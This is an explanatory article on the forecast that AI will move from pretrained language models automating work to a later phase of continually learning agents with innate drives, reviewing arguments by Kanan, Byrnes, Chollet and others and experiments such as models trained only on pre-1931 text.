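# Two-phase forecasts of AI: automation by pretrained models, then agents with online learning and innate drives

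## What the two-phase forecast says and who makes it

In the first phase of the two-phase forecast for artificial intelligence (AI), pretrained models automate a large share of existing human work. A pretrained model is a neural network trained on a very large body of existing data, usually to predict the next piece of text. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples, so the first phase is already under way. In the second phase, a different kind of system appears that keeps learning from its own experience and acts on built-in drives such as curiosity.

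The forecast has no single author. Several researchers hold versions of it, and most of them are trying either to build the systems of the second phase or to prepare for them. The versions differ in detail, but the reasoning runs through four claims:

1. Current models only recombine: they produce outputs by putting together concepts that they already have.
2. Recombination is enough to automate much of the work that people do now.
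3. Going further, for example to founding a new science, requires online learning and innate drives. Online learning means that a system's own experience changes its network during use. An innate drive is a reward signal that comes from the system's design and not from a task or a user.
4. Systems with these two features will form a distinct later phase. They will not grow out of present models by degrees.

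Some of these claims could be true and others false. If current models already form new concepts, the main reason for expecting a second phase disappears. Even if further progress does need online learning, engineers might add it to existing language models, which would improve the first phase rather than start a separate one.

### How a pretrained model works

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Large language models have hundreds of billions of them. Training starts with random weights and a large amount of text, which software splits into tokens (words or pieces of words). The network takes a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every possible next token. The training program then computes an error, normally −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually comes next. With natural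 logarithms, the error is 0 for p = 1, about 0.7 for p = 0.5 and about 4.6 for p = 0.01, so a confident wrong guess produces the largest error. The program adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the error, then repeats the process on more text.

Developers call this stage pretraining. It is a form of imitation learning, because the network learns to produce what a human writer would have written next. A finished model writes by picking a token according to its probabilities, adding it to the text and predicting again. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss why the method suits language. The number of possible words is finite, so a model can give each one a probability. Nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video.

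After pretraining, developers train the model further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for the results of its actions. At first, people mostly rated the model's answers, and training adjusted its weights to make highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Increasingly, developers set tasks that a program can check, such as coding problems and mathematical proofs, and reward the model for correct attempts. According to Transformer's 2026 overview, *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, this automatic checking accounts for much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use, although most of what the models know still comes from pretraining.

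After a company releases a model, its weights normally stay fixed, but the context changes from one use to the next. The context is the text and other input that the model can read while it produces an answer. If a user pastes in a firm's style guide, the model will write prose that follows it. This is in-context learning, in which information in the context improves the model's output without changing its weights. The improvement is lost in a new conversation that doesn't include the guide. Some products appear to remember their users because they store notes in a separate database and put them back into the context when needed. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares this to the main character of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body.

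An agent, in the current commercial sense, is a model running in a loop. A program called a harness gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model writes a request to use a tool, and the harness carries it out and adds the result to the model's context. The model then uses the longer context to write its next request. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the harness stops it. Willison (2026), in *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, dates a turning point to November 2025, when the models Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, each paired with its own coding harness, went from making frequent mistakes to being reliable enough for daily use. The loop does not change the model's weights. An agent can save notes and read them later, but they affect the model only as part of its context.

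### Two senses of "agentic"

In the software industry, "agentic" describes a system that uses tools and works through many steps toward a goal somebody gave it. Researchers who forecast a second phase often use the word for a system that chooses its own goals, acts on them, and is permanently changed by what happens. Coding agents are agentic only in the industry's sense, so they belong to the first phase, however long they run without supervision. For example, an agent that spends a week rewriting a company's software is a first-phase system because its user set the goal and its weights don't change during the work.

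The distinction limits the evidence for the forecast, because the successes of tool-using agents cannot show that the second phase has begun. But if such agents start to do things that recombination should not allow, the forecast is wrong about the limit of current models.

The term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) has become ambiguous in a similar way. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the term was once confined to technical papers and that its meaning has since shifted. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test.

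### Kanan's two paths

Christopher Kanan's essay *Retiring “AGI”* (2025), the clearest statement of the forecast, starts from the ambiguity of the term AGI. Kanan is a computer scientist at the University of Rochester who specialises in continual learning, another name for online learning. In the 2000s, he writes, AGI meant a machine with human-like generality, able to learn new tasks and adapt to new situations, but by the 2020s most companies used it for systems that could do most economically valuable work. He thinks these are separate goals with separate technologies, and predicts that serious researchers will drop the single term within a decade.

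Path 1 is economic automation. Kanan compares it to the ship's computer in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, which answers any question and operates the ship's equipment but has no goals of its own. The creativity of such systems is "mostly recombination", but they could give anyone the equivalent of a large virtual workforce. The danger, according to Kanan, is that a few owners will control them. Path 2 is the development of self-aware synthetic minds that learn continually and pursue their own aims.

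Kanan's eight reasons why the first path does not turn into the second consist of six shortcomings of language models and replies to two objections. Two of the shortcomings concern motivation. Kanan argues that language models have no intrinsic goals, because learning to predict the next token gives no reason to expect any. He also argues that they have no agency beyond what developers grant them, because without the loop and permissions that developers add, a model only takes in text and outputs text. The argument about goals relies entirely on next-token prediction, which is now only part of how developers train these models. Reinforcement learning rewards results, so it could in principle produce persistent tendencies to pursue them, though it would not necessarily produce anything like curiosity.

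The third shortcoming is the lack of lasting learning. Kanan compares a conversation to a growing Word document that the model never absorbs into its weights. This accurately describes how companies run their models.

He also holds that language models have no grounded world model, meaning a learned model of how the environment responds to actions, tied to perception and consequences. He compares them to a scholar without a body who reads for thousands of years, suddenly gains sight, and has to match what he sees to descriptions he once read. Experiments have given mixed results. Transformer describes one from 2022 in which researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. The network still developed an internal representation of the board and used it in play. In a later experiment, models learned to predict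 driving directions in New York City almost without error, but their internal map of the city contained nonsensical routes and impossible physics. A network can evidently build a model of its subject from sequences alone, but near-perfect predictions do not guarantee that the model is sound.

The remaining two shortcomings concern thought. In Kanan's view, language models lack metacognition. They do not detect gaps in their own knowledge, and their statements of confidence are only more text. He also says they think only by producing language, and only when prompted, whereas people can silently try out an idea and discard it. One objection is that recent models work through long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Kanan replies that this makes a model "talk more to think more", and that even hidden steps leave no workspace that lasts across tasks or days. The other objection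 is that agents already plan and use tools. Kanan replies that humans wrote the loop these agents run in.

Some of these reasons are stronger than others. Fixed weights, dependence on prompts, and human-written loops are features of present engineering that developers could change. Whether training gives a model a usable picture of the world or of its own knowledge is an empirical question, and newer models may do better than the ones Kanan had in mind. The reasons make a good case that systems of the first kind will not become systems of the second kind just by growing larger, but a weaker case that nobody could extend them into such systems. *Continual Learning Beyond Forgetting*, the abstract of a talk by Kanan, makes the gap look narrower because it describes his laboratory's methods for efficiently updating large pretrained models.

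Kanan lists five requirements for a human-like mind: continual learning as the normal way of operating, private simulation before acting, grounding in perception and action, metacognition, and a stable sense of self with lasting goals. Grounding requires at least that a system can choose what to attend to and what to learn next, in a real or simulated environment, and that the consequences update its internal model. It doesn't require a robot. This choice of what to learn is the closest thing in the essay to an innate drive. Kanan expects the first genuinely human-like systems by the mid-2030s, though he gives no calculation for the date, and says that they "will not be LLMs" (large language models).

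He is more definite about what Path 1 will never do well. He does not think it can invent new science, found a novel research programme or run a company as a visionary would, though he adds that few humans do these things either. He also does not expect the second path to replace the first, because many firms will still prefer a tool with limited permissions to an agent with its own aims, much as they use both spreadsheets and employees. In this version the phases overlap, because the first need not end when the second begins.

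### Where other researchers agree and differ

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's algorithms, also expects the decisive advance to come from outside language models. His *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) predicts that the successor will be a learning algorithm like that of the human cortex, which nobody yet understands, and argues in part that imitation learning cannot reproduce it. He differs from Kanan on how the change would happen. Byrnes guesses that once the new kind of system does anything impressive, it will take between zero and 30 person-years of further research to reach superintelligence. He thinks the result could well be catastrophic, while Kanan sees no reason for such minds to want humanity gone. *My AGI safety research* (Byrnes, 2026), published in December 2026, restates the core of his view, that the brain's learning algorithm is different from language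 models and more powerful.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and now heads AMI Labs, believes that "a few conceptual breakthroughs" still separate present methods from the intelligence of animals and humans. Like the other forecasters, he sees a role for curiosity in future systems. A machine that can identify which of its predictions are uncertain should act to test them, as infants drop toys from a highchair to see whether they fall. But in the conversation with Manyika, he expects AI to remain a tool for a long time, with people deciding what it works on. He also rejects the idea that a handful of people working in secret could solve the problem, which is hard to reconcile with Byrnes's view that the final step will be very short.

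David Silver and Richard Sutton come from reinforcement learning, a field Sutton helped found, and Silver was once his doctoral student. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton objects mainly that the weights of language models never change in use, and he puts skill with language at about "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". Silver, whose company Ineffable Intelligence raised more than $1 billion in April 2026, readily accepts the first phase; Transformer quotes him saying that generative language, video and code are "in good hands" without him. He wants to train systems without any human data, whereas Sutton accepts starting from prior knowledge as long as learning continues. Sutton also suspects that language models "might be at risk" once systems that keep learning exist, so he is less sure than Kanan that the two kinds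 of system will coexist.

### The view that present methods will extend without a break

Most specialists who think about advanced AI expect no second phase of this kind. Byrnes, who disagrees with them, estimates that probably more than 95% of people in AI alignment, safety and governance see language models as on a smooth path to superintelligence. His estimate does not come from a survey. He adds that many of these people, if asked directly, grant that the algorithms might change along the way, but answer every other question about the future as if they would not.

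The simplest argument for continuity is that larger models with more data and computation have kept improving, and the publication Transformer finds little hard evidence that this is about to stop. A pretrained model may therefore reach whatever threshold people care about before any alternative is ready.

*Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay on how progress might continue without theoretical breakthroughs, questions the need for online learning. It argues that context plus a good memory system can replace changes to the weights for most practical purposes. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 lend this some support. In this benchmark, an agent has to explore unfamiliar environments, infer the goal and work out the rules without verbal instructions. AGI Society reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's reasoning between requests.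 The improvement came from access to that earlier reasoning, with no new training. However, the benchmark does not test whether a system can accumulate skill over months, which is where Kanan and Sutton expect fixed weights to fail.

Others accept that the weights will have to change and think the methods for changing them are close. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that a model loses everything it learns in context when the conversation ends, but that recent research may have brought lasting updates closer than people commonly assume. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, is between the camps. Transformer quotes him as saying that existing techniques might scale up to AGI with some innovation, and that there is a roughly 50% chance that "one or two big ideas" are still missing. The smooth path would still be possible if those ideas turn out to be additions to pretrained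 models.

Some defenders of continuity go further and expect language-model agents to discover any missing paradigm themselves, so that even a radical change of method would come out of the first phase. Byrnes doubts this, and expects language models to help researchers in the way that programming libraries and search engines already do. He also argues that the new systems would be just as different from today's, and just as dangerous, if agents rather than people made the discovery.

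## The argument that a model with fixed weights can only recombine what it knows

The two-phase forecast starts from the claim that current models can only combine concepts they already have. Kanan states this without much argument. Byrnes defended it in detail in March 2026, and other researchers contested it at length. Byrnes argues that a network with fixed weights cannot do what a person does over years of study, even if it has learned to imitate people very well. If he is right, a model would gain new concepts only when developers train it further.

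### Why imitating a learner differs from learning

Byrnes takes his examples of real learning from outside language models. They include the deep Q-network, a 2013 program that taught itself Atari games; AlphaZero, which mastered board games by playing against itself; and the human brain. Each has a way to choose its next action and a way to permanently change its weights so that later actions will be better. Each can start with no skill, become an expert, and find strategies that nobody showed it. Byrnes thinks that people who work on language models often mistake this ability for memory. Longer contexts and better notes help a model keep track of information, but he does not think they build new knowledge. He writes that no set of notes could substitute for the 20 years in which a 15-year-old becomes a leading expert.

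His argument uses the Atari game Breakout. For each situation s and possible move a, a deep Q-network estimates the total future score, Q(s, a). Suppose that a move earns a reward r and leads to a new situation s′. The program then computes the error in its estimate:

error = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here max picks the best next move a′, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The program adjusts the weights to shrink the error and keeps playing, and after a million such steps it plays well.

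Now suppose someone trains a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to predict the deep Q-network's next move. The training data cover the deep Q-network's games from its first clumsy ones to its last. After training, the transformer's weights stay fixed, and it plays whatever move it predicts. Byrnes allows that it may play as well as the deep Q-network did in those games. He does not expect it to keep improving over the next ten million moves until it uses strategies absent from its training data. The deep Q-network could do that because its weights would keep changing. The transformer would have to get the same effect from its activations, the temporary numbers it computes while processing its context.

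An ideal imitator that could search every possible computer program for the one that best explained the data would find the deep Q-network's own learning program and run it. Training a transformer searches a much smaller space, limited to what a transformer can compute with fixed weights. Byrnes thinks it very unlikely that this space includes a complete second learning algorithm, with its own network and update rule, running for millions of steps. Developers also could not find the right algorithm by trying out many large ones, because running even one takes a lot of computation. He concludes that the only practical way to learn what such an algorithm will do after millions of steps is to run those steps and change the weights each time, which means running the learning algorithm rather than imitating it.

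Byrnes applies the same reasoning to imitating people. A language model can imitate a hypothetical person, Joe, as he is today. It can also imitate Joe after a month of studying introductory category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, because its training data include text by many people who know the subject. But Byrnes does not think it can imitate how Joe learns well enough to simulate him spending years building a field that does not exist yet.

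One critic rejected the conclusion, arguing that a model could learn by imitation to run a learning algorithm and that nothing in principle makes this impractical. Byrnes has no proof that it is impossible. His case rests on the scale and resources required, and it is strongest when each of the millions of steps depends on the ones before it. The argument also leaves a gap when forecasters use it to predict a second phase, because a model does not have to learn the way people do to arrive at a new concept, and a pretrained model starts with far more knowledge than a person.

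Other critics pointed out that developers train language models with reinforcement learning as well as imitation. Byrnes still regards imitation as the main source of the models' abilities, but he also makes a broader claim that does not depend on this. He thinks no training method, including reinforcement learning, can teach a network with fixed weights to reproduce what a large learning algorithm achieves by changing its weights over a long time.

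### The sealed box and the missing subject

Byrnes uses two thought experiments to show what he thinks is missing. He described one in a 2026 interview with Liron, the host of the podcast *Doom Debates*. Over thousands of years, people invented language, science, technology and a $100 trillion global economy without any training data from outside the planet. Byrnes imagines millions of language models sealed in a box for thousands of years, with a virtual world to explore but no new training data. He does not think they would keep inventing knowledge and building on it.

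In a shorter version, the box stays shut for 100 years and contains what Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Byrnes expects that human geniuses would come out with new sciences and new schools of philosophy, and that language models would produce nothing comparable. He thinks future models might match the people over one minute, because people can't form new concepts that quickly either.

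Both the people and the models in the box have a world to observe, but experience changes the people's brains and leaves the models' weights as they were. This answers the objection that the people received new data through their eyes and ears. A better objection is that nobody runs models this way. Developers keep collecting data and training new versions, so a series of models learns even if no single model does. Liron asked whether a program that watched a model, took notes and started a new training run every few days could overcome this limitation. Such a system would be learning by Byrnes's own definition, since its weights would change. Byrnes doubts that a closed group of language models could produce new concepts and train them into its own weights, but he treats this as a separate question.

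The other thought experiment could, in principle, be run. Developers would train a language model on data that excludes linear algebra (the mathematics of vectors and matrices) and everything that depends on it. They would then put one or more linear algebra textbooks in the model's context and ask it difficult questions whose answers are not in the books. Byrnes predicts that the model could not answer them or develop the subject further.

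His reason is that the subject's concepts depend on one another. For example, an eigenvector of a matrix A is a nonzero vector v for which Av = λv, where λ is a number. To follow this, a reader has to know what a matrix is and how it multiplies a vector. Almost every sentence in the book links one unfamiliar idea to another. A human student gets through it in weeks or months, and can read the later chapters because the earlier ones have changed her brain. The model would process the last chapter with the same weights it used for the first. Byrnes thinks it would do no better with the private notes of Arthur Cayley and Hermann Grassmann, who helped create the subject in the nineteenth century.

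Nobody had run this experiment when Byrnes proposed it, and his supporting evidence is indirect. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, which would make sense if models understand mainly what is in their weights. People doing very original work report that models get confused and fall back on familiar ideas. Models also do worse on private software that resembles nothing on the internet. This evidence fits his view, but also the simpler view that models learn less efficiently from context than from training. Byrnes added that mathematicians had not seen models produce useful new conceptual frameworks, but he wrote this before the AI-generated proofs of late 2026.

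### How far information can travel in one pass

Byrnes's prediction about the textbooks depends on how a transformer moves information. In a model with 100 layers, each token enters at layer 1 as a fixed list of numbers. Every layer revises the list and can use what the layer below computed for earlier tokens. Information therefore moves up through the layers and forward through the text, but never down through the layers. If the model works something out at layer 70 while reading token 12, it can use the result for token 72 only from layer 71 upward.

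This makes new concepts harder to understand when each depends on the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that the model has 100 layers and needs ten to understand each new concept. It could work on many unrelated concepts at once in the same ten layers. But if each concept depends on the previous one, it will understand matrices by layer 10 and matrix multiplication by layer 20, and it will run out of layers after the tenth concept, however long the textbook is.

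The model can get around this by writing. At the end of a pass, the software picks a token and feeds it back in at layer 1, so a result from the top layer can influence the bottom one. But a token chosen from 128,000 possibilities carries at most about 17 bits (log₂ 128,000), while a top layer of 10,000 16-bit numbers can hold 160,000 bits, more than 9,000 times as much. A long explanation can carry many more bits than one token, but the model has to rebuild the idea from the words each time it reads them.

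*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, puts upper bounds on the depth of a single pass. It defines depth as the longest chain of simple operations, such as adding two numbers, between one readable token and the next. The bound is 4,490 operations for the smallest Gemma 3 model tested, which has about 1 billion weights, and 11,662 for the largest, which has about 27 billion. The bound is therefore only 2.6 times as high for a model with about 27 times as many weights.

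The reason is clear from an approximate formula in Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, for a standard transformer with L layers, lists of d numbers and a text of S tokens:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

The formula rounds each logarithm up to a whole number. With L = 100, d = 8,192 and S = 131,072, the depth is 100 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 8,600. Doubling d adds only 400, while doubling the number of layers doubles the total. Sheffield and colleagues find that depth has grown slowly in openly available models. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist saying that the company's frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth. So developers have not been removing Byrnes's limit by making models bigger alone. However, the count restarts at every written token, because it is meant to estimate how much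 reasoning a model can do without writing it down. It does not limit what a model can achieve over thousands of tokens.

Huang, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought*, prove that intermediate steps can make a large difference in a very simple case. Their model sees n examples, each with an input x and an output y that equals the product of x and a hidden list w of d numbers. It has to work out w. A one-layer model that answers at once does best by taking a single step of gradient descent, the method by which training usually adjusts weights. When n is not much larger than d, this leaves a large error. If the model can first write down a series of estimates, it learns to take one step per estimate:

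new w = w − (η/n) X(Xᵀw − y)

X contains all the inputs, y contains all the outputs, and η is the step size. After enough steps, the model recovers w almost exactly.

This proof counts against the strongest reading of Byrnes's argument. The model was trained to imitate correct runs of gradient descent, and it could then run that learning algorithm with its own weights fixed. But this case is much easier than the ones that concern Byrnes. Each estimate is a full list of d numbers rather than a word, so it avoids the 17-bit channel. Everything the model has to learn also fits into one such list, and a new science does not.

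Developers could also widen the channel. *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) describes a network that returns its whole top-layer state to the bottom together with the chosen token, and reports performance equivalent to training on substantially more data. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) also gives the next token access to the outputs of individual layers. One participant in the debate with Byrnes had imagined such a change. The weights would then need to contain only a method of learning, and understanding could build up in the activations. Byrnes accepts that a network with a billion numbers in its running state could, in principle, imitate another network's billion changing weights. He does not believe that training would produce such a solution or that anyone could afford to run it. If he is wrong about this, the limit applies to the standard transformer and not to fixed weights in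 general.

### Whether notes can do the work of changed weights

Some critics deny a sharp difference between changing a model's weights and changing what it has read. To save computation, software stores many of the activations that a transformer computes for earlier tokens, and the model's next output depends on these as well as on its weights. If the model has written a good explanation of matrices, the activations at the end of that passage might hold a rich representation of the idea, and the model could use it when computing later tokens.

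There is some mathematics behind this reply. Suppose that a layer produces the list of numbers a when the model sees only a question, and a + Δ when it also sees some context. The next layer multiplies the result by a matrix of weights, W. Because aᵀa equals ‖a‖², the squared length of a,

W(a + Δ) = (W + WΔaᵀ/‖a‖²) a

The output is the same as if the model had never seen the context but had slightly different weights. *Learning without training* (2025) shows that in a simplified regression problem, the difference in weights equals one step of gradient descent. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the analysis and notes that the change has rank one, meaning it is the product of a single column and a single row. If W contains 10,000 × 10,000 numbers, 20,000 numbers are enough to specify such a change, whereas training could alter each of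 the 100 million separately.

The equation does not settle the dispute. It contains a, which depends on the question, so each new question requires a different change to W. It also holds for any Δ, whether or not the model learned anything from the context. Byrnes already accepts that a model can imitate a few weight updates in its context, but he denies that it can imitate millions. The problem of depth also applies to the stored activations, because the most processed ones are in the high layers, where only high layers can read them.

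The remaining option is text. The critic who defended stored activations argued that a model could write down its best understanding, which the early layers could then absorb quickly. Byrnes replied that the textbook already contains such explanations, so the model's notes only make it longer, and the model still has to make sense of it all from scratch on every pass. He does not believe that any text, however good, could explain eigenvectors in one pass to a model that had never encountered linear algebra.

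The critic answered that reinforcement learning could train a model to write explanations for itself. It might learn which analogies work on its own early layers, explain the same idea in several ways, and notice when an explanation had failed. This might be slow and messy, but so was the human history of linear algebra, which consists mostly of a handful of important contributions. He agreed that current models are bad at this kind of learning, that pretraining may not produce the necessary mechanisms, and that reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to get them. The two sides disagree about how much a model can understand in one pass from the best possible explanation, which neither had measured.

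A context that held months of work could let an agent pick up many habits of a workplace, but it would not answer Byrnes's objection. He thinks that even a context holding every one of the ten million Breakout moves would not make the transformer a learner. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates that 1 million tokens hold at most half an hour of computer work recorded as screenshots, 10 million hold about six hours, and 10 billion hold eight months. If text and audio are enough to represent the work, 40 million tokens might cover several months.

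Models are also getting better at using notes. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes a test in which the context includes an irrelevant note about an apple. Kimi K2.5 always mentions it, while Claude ignores it. This is progress in handling information, but ignoring the note doesn't require the model to understand anything new. *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, an essay by a researcher in the field, leaves open whether a combination of notes, retrieval of past experience and occasional retraining could be enough, or whether something more fundamental has to change.

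Even if Byrnes is right about linear algebra, his conclusion may matter less in practice than it seems. His critic suggested that AI research could be automated without new concepts that deep, because statistics, computer science and machine learning already have well-developed concepts and many easy improvements remain. The essay on continual learning similarly argues that even if a mathematician learns a new field more efficiently than a language model, the model may still reach new insights in it.

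### What Byrnes does not claim

Byrnes warned readers not to conclude from his argument that language models are stupid or that they could never scale to superintelligence. He also set aside whether some method of updating weights might work for them. Such a method would make the system a learner in his sense, so its success would not contradict his claims about fixed weights.

In the interview he withdrew an older prediction that language models would "plateau". He said the word was wrong because it implies that they stop improving in every direction, and even chess programs keep getting better at chess. He now says that language models will always remain weaker than people in some directions. He leaned towards thinking that these weaknesses would stop the models from taking over the world, but he was unsure. He also doubted, without much confidence, that the models would replace 80% of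 salaried jobs within a few years.

Byrnes thinks people form new concepts in everyday work as well as in science. Someone who packs groceries for long enough develops a feel for which items go well together, and he counts this as real continual learning. The example makes his claim broader and easier to test, because a company could check whether an agent with fixed weights improves at a routine job over several months.

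### Chollet's version: a library of memorised programs

François Chollet, who designed the first of the ARC benchmarks, makes a blunter argument in his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*. He describes a trained network as a complicated curve fitted to data, which works like a database that nobody can update once training ends. In his account, a language model learning to predict text stores millions of small text-processing programs along with facts, and a prompt acts as an address in this database. If a user asks how to sort a list in Python, in the style of a pirate, the model retrieves the facts about sorting and a program for changing style, then applies the program.

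The database can also return blends of its stored items, which is why the answers are often new as text. But Chollet thinks the model cannot create a new program when nothing in the database fits, so its success depends on how familiar a problem is, not how complex. He expects a model to fail on even a very simple problem if it is unfamiliar enough, whereas Byrnes is most concerned with long chains of new concepts.

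Some of Chollet's examples are well-known puzzles with tiny changes. Early versions of ChatGPT answered that ten kilos of steel and one kilo of feathers weigh the same, because the familiar trick question has one kilo of each. Another puzzle gives Alice N brothers and M sisters and asks how many sisters her brother has. The answer is M + 1, but models that got it right with the usual numbers often failed with others. Chollet also reports that language models without a calculator add numbers with only about 70% accuracy and do better with common digits than with rare ones, whereas a system that had learned the rule for addition would do equally well with both.

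These failures are good evidence that the models Chollet describes relied on memorised patterns, but they do not establish a permanent limit. He writes that developers patch failing prompts one at a time, with more than 25,000 people employed full time to supply corrected answers, and that a patched prompt still fails after a small change. Anyone can test this prediction by writing new variations. His broader statement that a model is "helpless" without a direct equivalent in its training data has not held up well. GPT-6 Astra's high scores on ARC-AGI-3, where an agent has to discover the rules of unfamiliar environments, are hard to explain if the model only looks up stored answers. Chollet could reply that the model assembled stored programs in a new order, but that is a much weaker claim than the one in his book.

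### Whether "recombination" predicts anything

A person can picture a fluffy pink microphone dropping from a helicopter into a stadium full of rabbits by recombining familiar concepts, without learning a new one. Byrnes uses this example to explain how models can do so much without learning, and he applies the same explanation to harder tasks. Mathematical Olympiad problems are officially original, he argues, but models have trained on tens of thousands of them, and there are only so many techniques for solving them. When a critic pointed out that models could complete eight-hour programming tasks, Byrnes answered that anyone who had read 2 billion lines of code could do so without learning anything new.

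Each of these explanations is plausible, but each came after models had succeeded. The same problem affects the argument of Jeremy Howard, who helped develop the first language models of the current kind. *Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs* collects remarks from a March 2026 podcast in which he says that models cannot go outside their training distribution, the range of material they learned from. His best evidence is a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run) that Claude wrote in Rust. According to Howard, it repeated a design choice that the creator of an older compiler now regards as a mistake and that nobody else had copied. This suggests that Claude borrowed from the older compiler, but one example cannot show that models do nothing else. Howard himself says that the limits of combining so much material are still unknown.

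A commenter on those remarks pointed out that if the training distribution includes everything anyone has written, plus everything a model could form by recombining it in "arbitrarily abstract ways", it is hard to say what would be outside it. A critic of language models can always explain a failure by saying that the task was too new, and a success by calling it recombination, so the idea of recombination can't be used to predict which tasks a model will succeed at. The commenter thought instead that models mostly fail because they lack information about the task. In his experience, they improved steadily as he supplied more of it.

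Liron objected more generally that similarity to the training data cannot mark a limit, because everything is in some sense similar to everything else. Every mathematical proof applies a small set of rules, and everything in the physical world consists of a few kinds of particle. The objection also applies to people. If Einstein's theories count as recombinations of earlier physics and mathematics, then being able only to recombine is not a limitation.

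*LLMs can't jump* (2026), a position paper from Google DeepMind, narrows the claim by dividing reasoning into three types. Deduction applies a rule to a case, and induction draws a rule from many cases. Abduction invents a cause or a new rule to explain one surprising result, and the paper argues that language models are weak at this. It says Einstein made such leaps by imagining physical situations. A tester would still need to know whether a model had invented an explanation or adapted one from its training data.

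Byrnes's reply to Liron was more useful because researchers can test it. He said that language models should break down when they have to build complex new ideas on top of other complex new ideas, with all of them in the context and none in the weights. Researchers could invent a subject and teach it to a model entirely through its context. Some problems would require ten unrelated new concepts, and others would require ten that each build on the one before, explained in text of the same length and quality. The model could take unlimited notes.

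If Byrnes is right, the model will do well on the separate concepts but get worse as the chain grows, even with extra notes and reasoning. A similar model that saw the subject many times in pretraining should succeed. If his critics are right, more writing will let the model handle longer chains, especially after reinforcement learning has trained it to explain things to itself. If the model fails because it lacks information, it should do about equally well on chains and on separate concepts once the explanations are complete.

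Byrnes himself has suggested tests like these. He guesses that if he spent a year inventing a complicated programming language in an unfamiliar style and kept it off the internet, he would use it better than Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could. To test the Breakout argument, researchers could end the training record before the teacher had finished improving, then check whether the imitator beat every score in the record.

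An invented subject would make a better first test than linear algebra. So much of physics, statistics and computer graphics depends on linear algebra that a model trained without it would also lack much of those fields, and might fail for that reason. The inventors would have to check that their subject wasn't an existing one under new names, because a model could then succeed just by translating the terms.

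## Experiments on learning beyond the training data

Researchers can test a model on a subject missing from its training data by training it only on old text. Books and newspapers from before 1931 contain no computer programs, so a model trained on nothing else can learn to write one only from the examples in its context.

### Models trained on old text

Talkie, a model released in April 2026, has 13 billion weights and learned from 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) compare it with a twin of the same design, which they trained on modern web pages with the same amount of computation. The twin scores higher on average on standard tests. Dropping the questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930 roughly halves the gap, and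 the two models perform about equally well in basic language understanding and in handling numbers.

For the coding test, Levine and colleagues tested pairs of old-text and web-trained models of several sizes on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. Each model had a few randomly chosen Python functions in its context and 100 attempts at each problem, which counted as solved if any attempt worked. The web-trained models, whose training data included plenty of code, did far better. The old-text models also solved some problems, and their scores rose slowly but steadily with the amount of computation used in training.

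Every correct program from the old-text models was either one simple line, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to a program in the context. In the most interesting case, the context contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie had to write the decoder. It copied the function and changed a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests that talkie understands inverse functions. They may be right, but a model that mostly copies the program in its context, with small random changes, could also make this edit in 100 attempts. Letter ciphers and subtraction were also familiar in 1930, so the model had to connect old ideas to a new notation, which is much easier than learning the chain of new concepts in Byrnes's linear-algebra example.

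Some later facts got into the training text, which can happen through wrongly dated documents or modern introductions to old books. An earlier talkie with 7 billion weights named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed New Deal laws, and the 13-billion version has learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. A few pages about Roosevelt would not teach a model Python, but they matter more for tests of whether it can anticipate later events or discoveries.

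Poor scans, by contrast, make the model look worse. Nothing was published digitally in 1930, so all of the text came from paper. In controlled tests, Levine and colleagues found that models trained on the output of conventional scanning software learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. The team planned to release a larger, GPT-3-level model in summer 2026, but its results do not appear to be public yet.

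Old text can also be used to test whether a model can make scientific discoveries. In February 2026 Hassabis proposed training a model on what people knew in 1911 and checking whether it could find general relativity, which Einstein published in 1915. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article based on a report in *Nature*, describes how Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. He then gave it descriptions of observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. One of its answers was that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it did not develop this further. It failed in most cases, even though Hla had also given it the thought experiment about a lift that helped Einstein towards general relativity.

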